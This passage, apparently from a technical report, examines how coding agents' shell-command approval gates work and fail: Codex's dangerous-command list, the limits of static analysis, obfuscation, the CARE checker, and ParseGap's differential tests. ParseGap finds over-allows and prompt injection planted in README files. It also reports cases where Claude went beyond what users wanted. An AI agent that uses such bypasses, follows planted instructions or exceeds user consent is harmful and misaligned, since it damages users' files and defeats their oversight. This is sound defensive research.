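Codex has such a short list, separate from the rules that users write. A Codex developer introduced it on 25 September 2025. In *core*, iceweasel-oai (2025) wrote that unless the user had explicitly approved one of these commands, Codex would always ask about it, regardless of the sandbox and the approval policy. The first example was `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, but the check conservatively covered every `git reset`. The early list also included `git rm` and forced uses of `rm`, and it applied to commands run with `sudo`.

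In early February 2026, the change that tightened the rules for safe Git commands also extended this list to cover branch deletion, forced `git clean`, and pushes that overwrite or delete work on a server. These pushes include `git push --force-with-lease`, the more careful form of a forced push.

On 13 February, McKinney (2026), in *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks*, removed all the Git entries from the list of dangerous commands. McKinney's reasons were that Codex had blocked harmless work, such as `git push --force-with-lease`, and that the list should cover only truly destructive operations, such as `rm -rf`. The checks for `rm` and for commands behind `sudo` remained. McKinney gives no figures for how often the Git checks had blocked harmless work.

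The removal didn't put these Git commands on Codex's safe list, which still has a strict check for read-only commands. A command on neither list depends on the approval settings and the sandbox. OpenAI says the sandbox blocks network access and limits writes to the project by default. It therefore stops a forced push to a server, but it doesn't protect new files in the project from a forced `git clean`, and Git has no copy of files that nobody has added to it. OpenAI could have dropped `--force-with-lease` from the list and kept the question about `git clean`.

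## Commands whose meaning is settled only at run time

The function `judge` in the previous section needs the words that a program will receive. A checker can work them out for `ls docs` but not for `ls "$dir"`, so the gate prompts the user about the second. This is safe, but agents use variables, wildcards and substitutions constantly, so it causes many prompts. A checker that can resolve more of these causes fewer prompts, but it is safe only if it detects the ones it can't resolve.

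### What a checker can compute from the text

A checker can compute a command's argument vector from the text if the command consists only of fixed literal words and the shell has no alias for the first word. Literal words contain ordinary characters, quotation marks and escapes, but no variables, substitutions, wildcards or leading tildes. For `ls "my docs"`, the result is `["ls", "my docs"]`, whatever is on the disk. The checker then knows which strings the program receives, but not which program `ls` runs or what that program does.

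No algorithm can do the same for the effects of arbitrary scripts. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) paraphrases Rice's theorem of 1953 as the statement that all interesting questions about program behaviour are undecidable. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The paper's example is an analyser that determines whether a variable has a constant value. A short script shows why this is impossible:

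```
dir=docs
./job
dir=src
```

Suppose `./job` can be any program. It runs in its own process and can't change the script's variables, so `dir` keeps the value `docs` if and only if `./job` never finishes. An analyser that could always determine whether `dir` stays constant could also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If the last line deleted a file instead of changing `dir`, whether the script deletes the file would also be undecidable.

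The theorem rules out an analyser that is right about every script, but an analyser can still be right about `ls docs` and answer "unknown" for other scripts. According to *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024), static analysis tools therefore often over-approximate or under-approximate what a program does. An over-approximation covers everything the program could do and some things it couldn't, which causes false alarms. An under-approximation leaves out some real behaviour. A gate that approves commands automatically has to over-approximate. If it treats `$dir` as any possible string and finds the command acceptable for all of them, then it is acceptable for the actual value too.

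### How expansion and execution interleave

The shell doesn't expand every word before it starts running commands, so a gate can't step in between the two stages. Greenberg and Blatt (2019) show why in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*. They wrote a mathematical definition of the POSIX shell, called Smoosh, that also works as a real shell. Each rule takes the shell's current state and a partly processed command, and gives the next state and what remains of the command. Smoosh followed the standard more closely than the seven existing shells they tested, which included Bash and dash.

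For a simple command, Smoosh expands the words from left to right, then expands and opens the redirections, then expands the assignments, and finally runs the program. The first of these steps can already run other programs. In `ls "$(cat target.txt)"`, the shell handles the substitution like this:

1. It creates a pipe, a channel with one end for writing and one for reading.
2. It starts a copy of itself, which runs `cat target.txt` and writes the output to the pipe.
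3. It reads the pipe until the output ends, and removes line breaks at the end of the text.
4. It waits for the copy to finish and records whether the command succeeded.
5. It puts the text in place of the substitution and continues the expansion.

The shell starts `ls` only after that. It must expand a command's words before running the command, and this expansion can involve running other commands, so the shell never has a complete list of final words before it starts executing.

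An expansion can also change state that later expansions depend on. If `n` is 1, `echo $((n += 1)) $n` prints `2 2`, because the arithmetic in the first word changes `n` before the shell expands the second. `echo $(touch new.txt) *.txt` includes `new.txt` in its output even if the file didn't exist when the gate checked the command. To predict that output by execution, the gate would have to run `touch`, the kind of action it is supposed to hold back until it has decided whether to allow it.

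To reproduce expansion, a checker would also need a copy of the shell's state, which in Smoosh includes variables, functions, aliases, options and the current directory. It would also need to match the particular shell, because by Greenberg and Blatt's count the standard calls behaviour "unspecified" in 70 relevant places and "undefined" in 17. They also built a tool that traces a script step by step in a simulated system. It can simulate pipes between copies of the shell but can't run external programs, because the shell's rules don't describe what `git` or `python3` does.

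Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues faced the same problem in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* when they tried to make scripts faster. Their compiler alternates with the running script, so it has access to the current state of the shell and the file system. A gate can do something similar by checking the words again after expansion, as Li's checker does.

### Following constants through a line

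In the tree for `ls "$dir"`, the argument is a `string` node that contains a `simple_expansion` node. The tree does not contain the variable's value.

Suppose the model writes `dir=docs && ls "$dir"`. The tree contains a `variable_assignment` node with a fixed value, followed by the same `ls` command. A checker can store the value and compute `["ls", "docs"]`, a technique known in compilers as constant propagation. Codex's function for plain commands doesn't do this and returns nothing for either line.

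When the assignment is part of the command that uses the variable, as in `dir=docs ls "$dir"`, the shell expands the arguments before it performs the assignment. `ls` therefore receives the old value of `dir`, and a checker that substituted `docs` would approve a different command from the one that runs.

As with wrapper commands, the checker should put the value into the list of words, not paste it into the command text and parse that again.

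These lines show how far the method goes:

| Line | What the checker can establish about `dir` in `ls` |
|---|---|
| `dir=docs && ls "$dir"` | `docs` |
| `for dir in docs src; do ls "$dir"; done` | `docs`, then `src` |
| `if [ -d docs ]; then dir=docs; else dir=src; fi; ls "$dir"` | `docs` or `src` |
| `(dir=docs); ls "$dir"` | nothing, because the assignment ends with the subshell |
| `dir=docs; source settings.sh; ls "$dir"` | nothing, because the file may change `dir` |
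| `read -r dir < target.txt; ls "$dir"` | nothing, because the value comes from a file |

If a variable has a few possible values, the checker can judge the command once for each value. The number of combinations can double with each additional `if`, so the checker needs a limit beyond which it asks the user.

Even the first line depends on the state of the shell. If `declare -u dir` ran earlier in the same session, Bash converts the value to capitals and `ls` receives `DOCS`. Bash also computes some variables itself, such as `RANDOM`, whatever the script assigns to them. Constant tracking is therefore reliable only for ordinary variable names in a fresh shell with known settings.

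When the value remains unknown, the checker must determine whether the policy would accept every possible value. If the policy lets `ls` read every directory, the checker can approve `ls "$dir"` only if the policy also allows every `ls` option, because the value might begin with a hyphen. `ls -- "$dir"` doesn't need that second condition, since `--` marks the end of the options. If the policy limits `ls` to the project, the checker can't approve either version automatically.

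Research tools can follow values much further. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, which simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values. SaSh collects the conditions that hold on each path through the script, and a solver then checks whether any path leads to a harmful result.

The main example given for SaSh is a 2015 bug in the updater of Steam, a platform for computer games. The script used a command substitution to find its own directory, stored the result in a variable, and later deleted everything under that directory. If a user started the script from inside the directory, a `cd` command failed, the variable stayed empty, and the script deleted files starting at the root of the disk. SaSh analyzes both what happens if `cd` succeeds and what happens if it fails. In the second case, it records that the variable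 is empty and reports the deletion. This takes 4.8 seconds, although the assignment and the deletion are 342 lines apart.

SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 programs and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. ShellCheck, the usual tool for finding errors in shell scripts, found 42. But SaSh assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests for failure, and it ignores malicious inputs, because otherwise it would warn about most uses of `rm`. Its warnings are therefore useful to a gate, but the absence of a warning isn't a reason to approve a command that an attacker may have influenced.

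### Each dynamic form and its safe response

Variables are the easiest case, because quotes at least fix the number of arguments. Other forms leave more open:

| Form | Example | What the tree shows | What it can't show | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| variable | `ls "$dir"` | the variable's name and the quotes | the value | approve only if any value is acceptable |
| command substitution | `ls "$(cat target.txt)"` | both commands | the inner command's output | judge the inner command and treat its output as unknown |
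| wildcard | `ls *.txt` | the pattern | the matching names and their number | approve only if any matching names are acceptable |
| `eval` | `eval "$task"` | `eval` and the variable | the code that the shell will run | ask |
| alias or function | `ls docs` | the name `ls` | a new meaning given to `ls` earlier | run the command in a clean shell |
| sourced file | `source settings.sh` | the file's name | the commands in the file | ask |
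| encoded text | `base64 -d job.txt \| sh` | a decoder and a shell | the decoded commands | ask |
| interpreter code | `python3 -c 'print(2)'` | the code as one string | what the code does | ask |

**Command substitution.** A command substitution can appear outside ordinary arguments, such as in an assignment or a redirection target. *longline 0.15.3* treats a `[[ ... ]]` conditional as an empty statement, which it allows, but one of its own tests checks that it finds a `cat` command in a substitution inside the conditional.

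A command substitution hides the most when it replaces the program name. In `"$(cat tool.txt)" --version`, the tree contains the complete `cat` command, but the outer command has only an argument and no known program. The checker could read `tool.txt` itself, but the file might change before the shell reads it, perhaps through an earlier command in the same line. Li's checker requires the program name to be fixed text. A checker without that rule could safely approve this line only if it allowed every program on the machine.

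**Wildcards.** A file name matched by a wildcard can act as an option. If a directory contains a file called `-l`, then `ls *` prints the long form of the listing, because `ls` receives `-l` just as if the user had typed it. `ls ./*` avoids this, since every result then starts with `./`. A checker can use that prefix to rule out unexpected options, but it can't determine from the command how many files will match. If nothing matches, Bash by default passes the pattern itself to the command.

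The built-in command **`eval`** joins its arguments with spaces and runs the result as shell code. If the only argument is a fixed string, as in `eval 'ls docs'`, a checker can parse that string as it would the script passed to `bash -c`. But `eval` runs the code in the current shell, so changes to variables and functions persist. In Smoosh, `eval` reads and runs one command at a time, as the shell itself does with a script.

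If a program assembles a command string while it runs, the checker must account for every string that could result. *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* (2018) discusses a script that builds a command from fragments in loops, with unknown starting values and an unknown number of repetitions. Existing analysers may fail on such code. *SEA* (2017) describes an analysis that is reliable for strings executed as code, but only in a small invented language without procedure calls or objects. A gate for Bash has no comparable analysis to rely on, so it should ask the user.

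**Aliases and functions.** The tree for `ls docs` is the same whether `ls` is the usual program or a function defined earlier. Bash ignores aliases in scripts by default, so they mainly affect agents that type into a user's terminal. Functions work in both scripts and terminals, and Bash can also load them from a startup file or the environment. The remedy is to start a fresh shell for each command, with fixed startup files and a controlled environment. If an agent keeps one shell open, its gate has to check each definition before the shell runs it.

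**Sourced files.** Python developers often run `source .venv/bin/activate` to switch to a project's packages, so a gate that prompts for approval of every `source` command will annoy them. The gate could parse the file and check its contents, but the file may load others or change before it runs. A policy can instead allow particular files that the agent has no permission to modify. After any sourced file, the checker should discard the constants it has tracked.

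**Interpreter code.** Tree-sitter also has a Python grammar, so a gate could parse the string after `python3 -c`. This would help it show the code to the user, but Python programs can also compute file names and build new code while they run, so parsing them has the same limitation as parsing shell commands.

### Obfuscation

An attacker may write a command in a strange form so that a checker won't recognise it. How much a parser helps depends on whether the text still determines what the command does.

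Odd quoting and escapes change only how a command looks, so a checker can recover `ls docs` from `l"s" docs` and `l\s docs` by removing them as Bash does. The form `$'...'` is also fixed text, though it can contain numeric codes for characters. A checker that doesn't decode these codes should treat the word as unknown, as longline does.

A program name split between two variables is harder to recover, but a checker can do it by tracking constants if both values are fixed in the same line.

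When a command's text comes from a file, the network or a calculation at run time, a checker can only flag it. If the text is encoded, a checker can sometimes decode it without running anything. For example, `bHMgZG9jcw==` is `ls docs` in base64, a common way to write data as plain text. But the decoded text may contain another layer of encoding, or the attacker may use an encoding that the checker doesn't know. Decoding can therefore expose a harmful command, but it can't establish that an unfamiliar one is harmless. The program that receives the result is a more dependable sign, because the tree shows a pipe into `sh` however the data is encoded.

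### CARE's four scores

CARE, the checker by Liu and colleagues, tries to detect disguised and dangerous commands without asking about everything dynamic. It first applies a fixed series of rewrites in one pass, without executing anything. The rewrites remove wrappers, simplify quotes and escapes, decode some encodings and resolve simple variable tricks. CARE keeps the original words beside the rewritten ones so that later steps can examine both. Liu and colleagues call the process bounded normalisation and don't claim that it recovers a command's full meaning.

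CARE then parses the result with bashlex and computes four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures | Sample values | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| semantic | the kind of program, with additions for risky options | read-only 0; unknown program 0.35; network transfer 0.40; destructive 1.00 | 0.3 |
| path | the most sensitive path, and whether the command reads or writes it | project file 0; reading in `/etc` 0.10; writing there 0.70 | 0.3 |
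| pattern | the strongest match among 139 rules for known attack techniques | a rule's confidence, reduced if it doesn't come from the most trusted public catalogue | 0.3 |
| structure | the riskiest construct in the tree | plain pipe 0.05; substitution 0.30; `eval` 0.90; pipe into an interpreter 1.00 | 0.1 |

The total is the weighted sum. For one disguised destructive command, CARE recovers the plain form and gives it 0.95 for semantics, 1 for its path, 1 for its pattern and 0.90 for structure:

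0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.975

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or more, and warns about the rest, so it denies this one. No single score can reach 0.35 alone, because the largest weight is 0.3. CARE therefore has extra rules that turn a warning into a denial, for example if the command writes to a protected path or touches a stored secret.

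The remaining warnings go to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which receives the command, its total score and the rules that matched. The model is instructed to answer "dangerous" if in doubt. One command used `rsync` to copy build files to another machine. Its score was 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the limit for denial, and the model allowed it.

These weights can also let unrecognized programs through. A program missing from CARE's list of about 250 names gets a semantic score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total. If nothing else about the command looks suspicious, the total stays below 0.15 and CARE allows the command. A gate with a positive specification would require approval instead. When bashlex can't parse the text, CARE denies it outright only if it contains a high-risk word. CARE is therefore closer to a sophisticated denylist than to the fail-closed checkers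 described earlier.

### How well CARE works

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. The F1 score in this table combines the share of dangerous commands that the checker blocked with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous. In the static version, which uses no language model, every warning counts as a block.

| Checker | F1 | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Mean time |
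|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE with the judge | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE, static version | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| language model judging every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| best static rule baseline | 72.62% | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |

CARE clearly beats the other methods here, but both versions let through 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, CARE with the judge would miss 24 of every 100 dangerous commands and block about 90 harmless commands in 10,000. The judge changed only three verdicts, all on harmless `rsync` commands, and a difference that small could be chance.

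They also switched off one part of the static version at a time. F1 fell by 1.79 points without the syntax tree and structure score, 16.95 without the path score, and 26.68 without the semantic score. This fits the earlier finding that a checker needs knowledge about programs more than a better grammar. The test is weak evidence about attackers who study the parser, because most of its commands came from general collections.

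The obfuscation test used 50 dangerous commands, each disguised in five ways. The static version of CARE caught 91.6% of the 250 disguised commands, and the version with the judge caught 90.8%. Both did best on commands hidden in wrappers, at 98%, and worst on escapes and encodings, at 84%. Liu and colleagues report escapes and encodings as one group, so we can't tell how many of the misses a more exact treatment of escapes would have prevented. False alarms were more common than in the main test. CARE with the judge blocked 11.60% of the safe commands, some of which Liu and colleagues had chosen because they look dangerous.

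In the hardest test, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and Liu and colleagues ran them in a sandbox. Without a checker, 74.83% ran successfully. The static version reduced this to 37.33%, while the version with the judge reduced it only to 52.50%, allowing about 90 more commands to succeed than the static version did. Some successful commands may not have done real damage, so the comparison between checkers is more informative than the absolute figures.

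The judge had approved commands that the static scores had flagged. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the same model wrote and judged the commands, but they haven't yet tested other pairs of models. They recommend the static version where limiting harm matters more than avoiding false alarms. Their experiments count every warning in that version as a refusal, but a coding agent could usually ask its user instead. In the main test, the user would have had to decide on 117 of the 549 commands.

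## Testing the checker against a real shell

A checker with a node allowlist, program specifications and path rules can still approve a command it should reject, because each part depends on what its developer believes about Bash and the programs Bash starts. Unit tests don't expose a wrong belief if the same developer writes the expected results. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs, in this case the checker and the shell, and compares what they do.

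### One differential test

The tester first gives the command text to the checker and records the verdict. Whatever the verdict, Bash then runs the same text in a disposable container, while monitors record which programs start and which files change. The last step compares these effects with the policy:

```
differential_test(text, policy):
    verdict = checker(text, policy)          # runs nothing

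    reset the container's workspace
    effects = run("/bin/bash", "-c", text)   # inside the container
    forbidden = effects that policy prohibits

    if forbidden is empty:
        return INACTIVE
    if verdict == ALLOW:
        return OVER_ALLOW
    return STOPPED
```

Suppose the policy allows only `git log`, and the text is `git log --oneline -5; date`. A prefix rule approves it. In the container, Bash starts `git` and then `date`, which the policy doesn't allow. The test records this as an over-allow, meaning an automatic approval of a command whose effects the policy forbids. If the text ends in the typo `dat` instead, the prefix rule still approves it, but Bash finds no such program and nothing forbidden happens. The test marks this text as inactive and leaves it out of the count.

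Attack strings from a generator are often broken in this way. Counting them would credit a checker for stopping commands that do nothing, or penalize it for approving them.

A parser differential doesn't always produce an over-allow either. tree-sitter-bash mishandles the spaces in `echo 1 \ 2 \ 3`, but this breaks no rule because `echo` only prints its arguments. A tester should still keep the case, because the same misreading could matter with a program that writes to the file it is given.

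The label "inactive" applies only to one run in one workspace. `uniq names.txt short.txt` overwrites `short.txt` only if `names.txt` exists, so a test in an empty folder would miss the overwrite. The workspace therefore needs realistic contents, including a Git repository, symbolic links and files that a command could damage.

The monitors can also help find the cause of an over-allow. On Linux, strace prints the argument vector of every program Bash starts, and the tester can compare it with the words the checker judged. Bash runs built-in commands such as `echo` itself, so strace doesn't list them as programs, but Bash's `-x` option prints them after expansion.

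### How ParseGap applies the method

Li's ParseGap runs this test on eight production agents in their versions of November 2026. It calls each vendor's own checker instead of a copy of its rules, since a copy could have different faults. Bash 5.2 runs each text in a Linux container without network access. ParseGap resets the workspace before every run and uses three monitors:

- strace records each program that starts successfully;
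- a comparison before and after the run finds changes at two monitored locations outside the project;
- checksums reveal changed, new and deleted files in the project, with Git's own files counted separately.

An allowed program could write to some other folder without these monitors detecting it. Reading a private file doesn't count, because the threat model excludes it.

Li assembled six suites of attack commands:

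| Suite | Contents | Active commands |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Replay | attack examples from public advisories | 33 of 34 |
| SyntaxMatrix | combinations of grammar forms | 405 of 420 |
| Attack-1K | commands made from adversarial templates | 968 of 1,007 |
| Fuzz-3K | mutated commands | 2,685 of 3,000 |
| Attack-BinSem | documented uses of utilities that have side effects | 55 of 57 |
| Workspace-Integrity | changes to project files and Git's files | 28 of 28 |

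Together they contain 4,174 active commands. The filter removed 372 others, most of them mutated ones.

CVE-Replay has 34 examples, far fewer than the 171 advisories Li counted by distinct identifier. Li's count is also a poor measure of how common such flaws are, because two-thirds of the advisories concern OpenClaw. A project can have many advisories because it has many flaws or because many people are examining it.

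Li tests the checkers under three policies. The first is read-only and allows 18 inspection programs, six Git subcommands and restricted uses of `find` and `sed`. It forbids every lasting file change and every program outside the list. The second resembles a policy for ordinary development, with eleven allow entries, including `npm test`, and deny rules for programs such as `rm` and `curl`. The third allows a broad set of programs and relies on deny rules to stop the dangerous ones.

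Li used only the read-only policy to determine which commands are active, then used the same commands for all three policies. Some of them may do nothing that the third policy forbids, so an approval under that policy isn't necessarily an over-allow.

*ParseGap* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who also built ShellPlan, a rival to the checkers in the study. Li tested the checkers unmodified and relied on observed effects, which limits how far this competing interest could influence the results. But Li hasn't yet released the test data, so nobody else can repeat the full study. The sample also leaves out closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated benchmarking, and Claude Code is not among the eight in the sample.

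### Parsing, utility arguments and confinement

Li classifies over-allows by where the approval and the actual execution diverge:

- At the parsing boundary, the checker and Bash disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains, and the checker approves the text because of that disagreement.
- At the utility boundary, they agree about the commands and words, but a program's arguments, an assignment in front of it or a redirection has a forbidden effect.
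- At the confinement boundary, the gate runs the command with weaker operating-system limits than the user configured, and the command does something that the configured sandbox would have prevented.

In Codex CLI, a user can select the read-only sandbox and also add an allow rule for `uniq`. If the model then proposes `uniq` with an output file, Codex parses the command correctly but doesn't recognise the second operand as a file to write, which is a utility error. Because the allow rule matched, Codex also runs the command without the sandbox, which would have blocked the write.

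This happened in 39 of the 55 utility cases, although the read-only sandbox by itself had prevented lasting changes to the monitored files in all 55. OpenAI's documentation says that an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox, so this weakness is also a documented design. But a user who starts Codex in read-only mode and adds rules for a few inspection programs probably doesn't expect those rules to remove the write protection.

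Behind all the violations, Li found 17 root causes, after merging variants that led a checker through the same decision:

| Kind of cause | Number |
|---|---|
| parser differential | 7 |
| gap in the handling of utilities, environment variables or redirections | 5 |
| fault in the order of permission rules | 1 |
| fault in confinement or in a classifier of dangerous commands | 2 |
| permissive default when no user is present | 2 |

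Some of the parser differentials arise because a checker rewrites or masks part of the text and then applies its rules to the result, which differs from what Bash receives. The last row covers agents that approve commands by default when they run without a user. Li reports these separately because the behavior is documented and isn't a checker defect.

One of the seven parser differentials is a defect in tree-sitter-bash that can hide a second command from the checkers of Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. Li reported the newly found defects privately on 22 November 2026 and gave the developers 90 days, until 20 February 2027, before publishing the full details.

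No public fix for the grammar has appeared. The change log in Debian (2026) ends at version 0.25.1, which Li names as affected, and its latest entry is from June. Google (2026) lists Gemini CLI 0.64.0, released on 13 October, as the latest stable version, which is older than the 0.70.0 Li tested. Both releases predate the private reports, so they couldn't contain a fix made in response. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects, so users of those agents may not get a fix.

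### What the eight checkers approved

The table gives the results under the read-only policy. The two columns of attack results count only active commands.

| Checker | Method | Adversarial templates approved, of 968 | Harmful utility uses approved, of 55 | Harmless read-only commands escalated, of 161 | Other commands wrongly approved, of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | tokens | 45.9% | 41 | 2.48% | 12 |
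| Cline | regular expressions | 42.7% | 44 | 0% | 219 |
| Qwen Code | tree-sitter | 43.3% | 47 | 1.86% | 53 |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter | 9.3% | 41 | 2.48% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter | 4.2% | 41 | 3.73% | 39 |
| Codex CLI | tree-sitter | 2.1% | 39 | 22.98% | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter | 0.9% | 20 | 17.39% | 2 |
| Continue | hand-written parser | 2.5% | 9 | 11.18% | 18 |

The template column seems to favour parsing. The two text-based checkers approved more than 40% of the commands, while four of the five tree-sitter checkers approved less than 10%. Qwen Code, the fifth, approved 43.3%. Li traces this to rule precedence, which let a user's allow rule override an "ask" verdict that another part of the checker had already reached. Continue doesn't use tree-sitter, yet it approved fewer templates than OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

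These figures therefore don't isolate the parser's effect. The checkers also differ in their rules for redirections, their lists of forbidden options and their handling of commands they don't recognise. Continue, Mistral Vibe and Codex escalate far more harmless commands than the others, and a checker that escalates more often will approve fewer attacks whatever parser it uses. Cline's built-in check doesn't implement the same read-only policy. Because commands made from one template resemble each other, a single fault can account for many approvals.

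Li didn't test several parsers in the same checker with its rules unchanged, which would have been a cleaner experiment. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who removed the syntax tree from CARE and found that accuracy fell only slightly. That test may understate how much parsing helps against an attacker.

All eight checkers approved some of the 55 uses in the utility column, even though they and Bash agreed on every command boundary. Eighteen of the 55 start another program. Mistral Vibe has hand-written checks for 15 programs but still approved seven of those 18 uses. An early version of ShellPlan without utility specifications approved 32 of the 55.

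Some published attacks also still worked. Of the 33 active examples in CVE-Replay, Continue approved 2, Mistral Vibe 4, Codex 7, Gemini CLI and OpenCode 10 each, Roo Code 17, and Cline and Qwen Code 21 each. Developers could have tested their checkers against such examples as soon as the advisories appeared.

Several checkers approved many more of the same 968 templates under the policy that relies on deny rules. Gemini CLI's approval rate rose from 4.2% to 22.3%, OpenCode's from 9.3% to 36.4%, and Qwen Code's from 43.3% to 87.0%. Part of the increase is legitimate, because that policy permits more. Cline and Continue approved the same share under all three policies, probably because both rely on built-in rules.

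### From a wrong verdict to a real effect

A wrong verdict in a component test may never matter, for example if the model refuses to propose the command or another part of the agent blocks it. To test this, Li ran all eight complete agents with two models, gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4.1-flash. Each model had 46 trials with commands that exercise the weaknesses already found. Of these, 33 were under rules meant to restrict the agent and 13 were in permissive modes.

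Each model also had 28 control trials, in which a harmless command should run or a gate should stop a forbidden one. All 56 controls gave the expected result. Without them, a successful attack might only have shown that the gate was switched off.

| Configuration | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|
| restriction rules | 32 of 33 reached their target | 24 of 33 |
| permissive mode | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

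Under the restriction rules, the gates contributed little to the failures. They blocked only one of the chosen commands as written, which Qwen Code's check for file edits stopped with both models. In six other cases, deepseek-v4.1-flash made no shell call. In the remaining two, it put the command inside a wrapper, and Mistral Vibe asked for approval.

These shares don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed, because Li selected the commands and directly asked the models to run them. A smaller set of trials came closer to prompt injection by placing the instructions in a project's `README.md`. In OpenCode, 4 of 4 attacks succeeded with gpt-5.6-luna and 2 of 4 with deepseek-v4.1-flash. In Roo Code, the results were 5 of 5 and 1 of 5. The model mattered a good deal in these trials, but a gate has to work with whichever model the user selects.

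Another experiment gave ten models the same 25 attack tasks behind different gates. Without a gate, 146 of the 250 runs reached their target. Roo Code's gate reduced this to 138, Cline's to 129 and OpenCode's to 39. All 39 successes against OpenCode used output redirections, which its rules did not cover. A tree-sitter parser gives redirections their own nodes, so OpenCode's developers could close this gap by adding a rule.

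### What stricter checking costs

A checker could avoid every over-allow by never approving anything. Its test results therefore need a second measure, the escalation rate, which is the share of harmless commands that it sends to a person. Li measured this on 161 read-only commands. Applied to a session with 200 such commands, the rates of the three checkers with the fewest wrong approvals in the table's last column and in Li's ShellPlan test give:

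| Checker | Escalation rate | Prompts per 200 commands | Commands until the 50th prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellPlan | 7.45% | about 15 | about 670 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.39% | about 35 | about 290 |
| Codex CLI | 22.98% | about 46 | about 220 |

OpenCode would ask about 5 of the 200. Codex would prompt roughly 41 more times, but it approved 2 of the 316 commands that weren't read-only, while OpenCode approved 48.

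Escalation rates depend heavily on which commands the tester includes. Li began with 184 candidates and removed 20 script fragments that couldn't run alone and three commands with options that exist only on macOS. With all 184, the rate for Codex rises to 30.98%, or about 62 prompts in 200 commands. In recorded agent sessions from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, Codex would have escalated 27% of 456 read-only steps. Continue escalated 11.18% of the test commands but 68% of 564 steps in a wider set of recorded sessions. Developers can get a more relevant rate by measuring escalation on commands their own agent has proposed.

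More prompts help only if users read them. Chen and Lin cite a 93% approval rate from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes how people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. If that rate applied to the 46 prompts from Codex, the user would approve about 43 and refuse three harmless commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept every dialogue. They may find plans easier to judge than shell commands, or disagree with plans more often for reasons unrelated to safety.

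In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also directly measured how often people stop a dangerous command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the rates in the table, a Codex user would reach the 50th prompt after about 220 read-only commands and a ShellPlan user after about 670.

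That comparison may be biased. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose, and people in long sessions may have differed from the others in more than the number of prompts. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automatic judge. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is low enough that the main finding would hold even with considerable bias.

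ParseGap counts "ask" as a success for the checker because the gate didn't approve the command automatically, but the command still runs if the user approves it. The over-allow rate therefore measures only the checker's mistakes. The risk to the user's files also depends on whether the user approves escalated commands.

Too many prompts can lead users to weaken permission checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips these checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks, so a strict checker provides no protection in them.

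A gate can instead send unclear commands to a model to judge. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic reported that the judge missed 17% of an earlier set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A judge doesn't get tired, but its errors are another reason to approve as many harmless commands as possible with fixed rules.

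### A test plan for a new checker

A developer can start testing a new checker with a small set of harmless commands and one narrow policy. The cases below assume a policy that allows only `echo`, with any arguments. `⏎` stands for a line break.

| Area | Text | What Bash does | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| quoting | `echo "it's late; really"` | runs one command | allow |
| quoting | `echo one\;two` | runs one command | allow, or ask if the checker doesn't decode backslashes |
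| newlines | `echo one ⏎ date` | runs two commands | ask |
| newlines | `echo "one ⏎ date"` | prints two lines of text | allow |
| errors | `echo one ⏎ )` | prints `one`, then reports an error | ask |
| shell versions | `echo ${ date; }` | depends on the version | ask |

The tester can generate many more quoting cases from these. GitHub's draft specification derives new inputs by moving an operator into quotation marks, which should turn two commands into one. It also recommends recording which of the splitter's states and transitions the tests reach, so that the developer notices if no test covers, say, a quotation mark inside a substitution.

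GitHub's relations concern command names, and some don't hold for verdicts. For example, adding a redirection leaves the name unchanged but can require a stricter verdict. The tester therefore needs one list of changes that must leave the verdict unchanged and another of changes that must make it stricter. Where possible, the expected results should come from running the commands in Bash.

The **newline** tests should include a backslash at the end of a line, a comment line, a here-document and Windows line endings, which are a carriage return followed by a newline. GitHub's specification also treats a carriage return by itself as a separator, whereas Bash on Linux treats it as an ordinary character in a word. GitHub's splitter therefore produces two segments from a command with an unquoted carriage return, which Bash reads as one command. This parser differential would usually cause an unnecessary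 prompt, but tests with only ordinary newlines would miss it.

For **errors**, the tester can compare the parser's result with Bash's:

| | The parser reports no error | The parser reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bash accepts the text | compare the commands and words | expect a prompt, and record a gap in the grammar |
| Bash rejects the text | the grammar is too permissive | expect a prompt |

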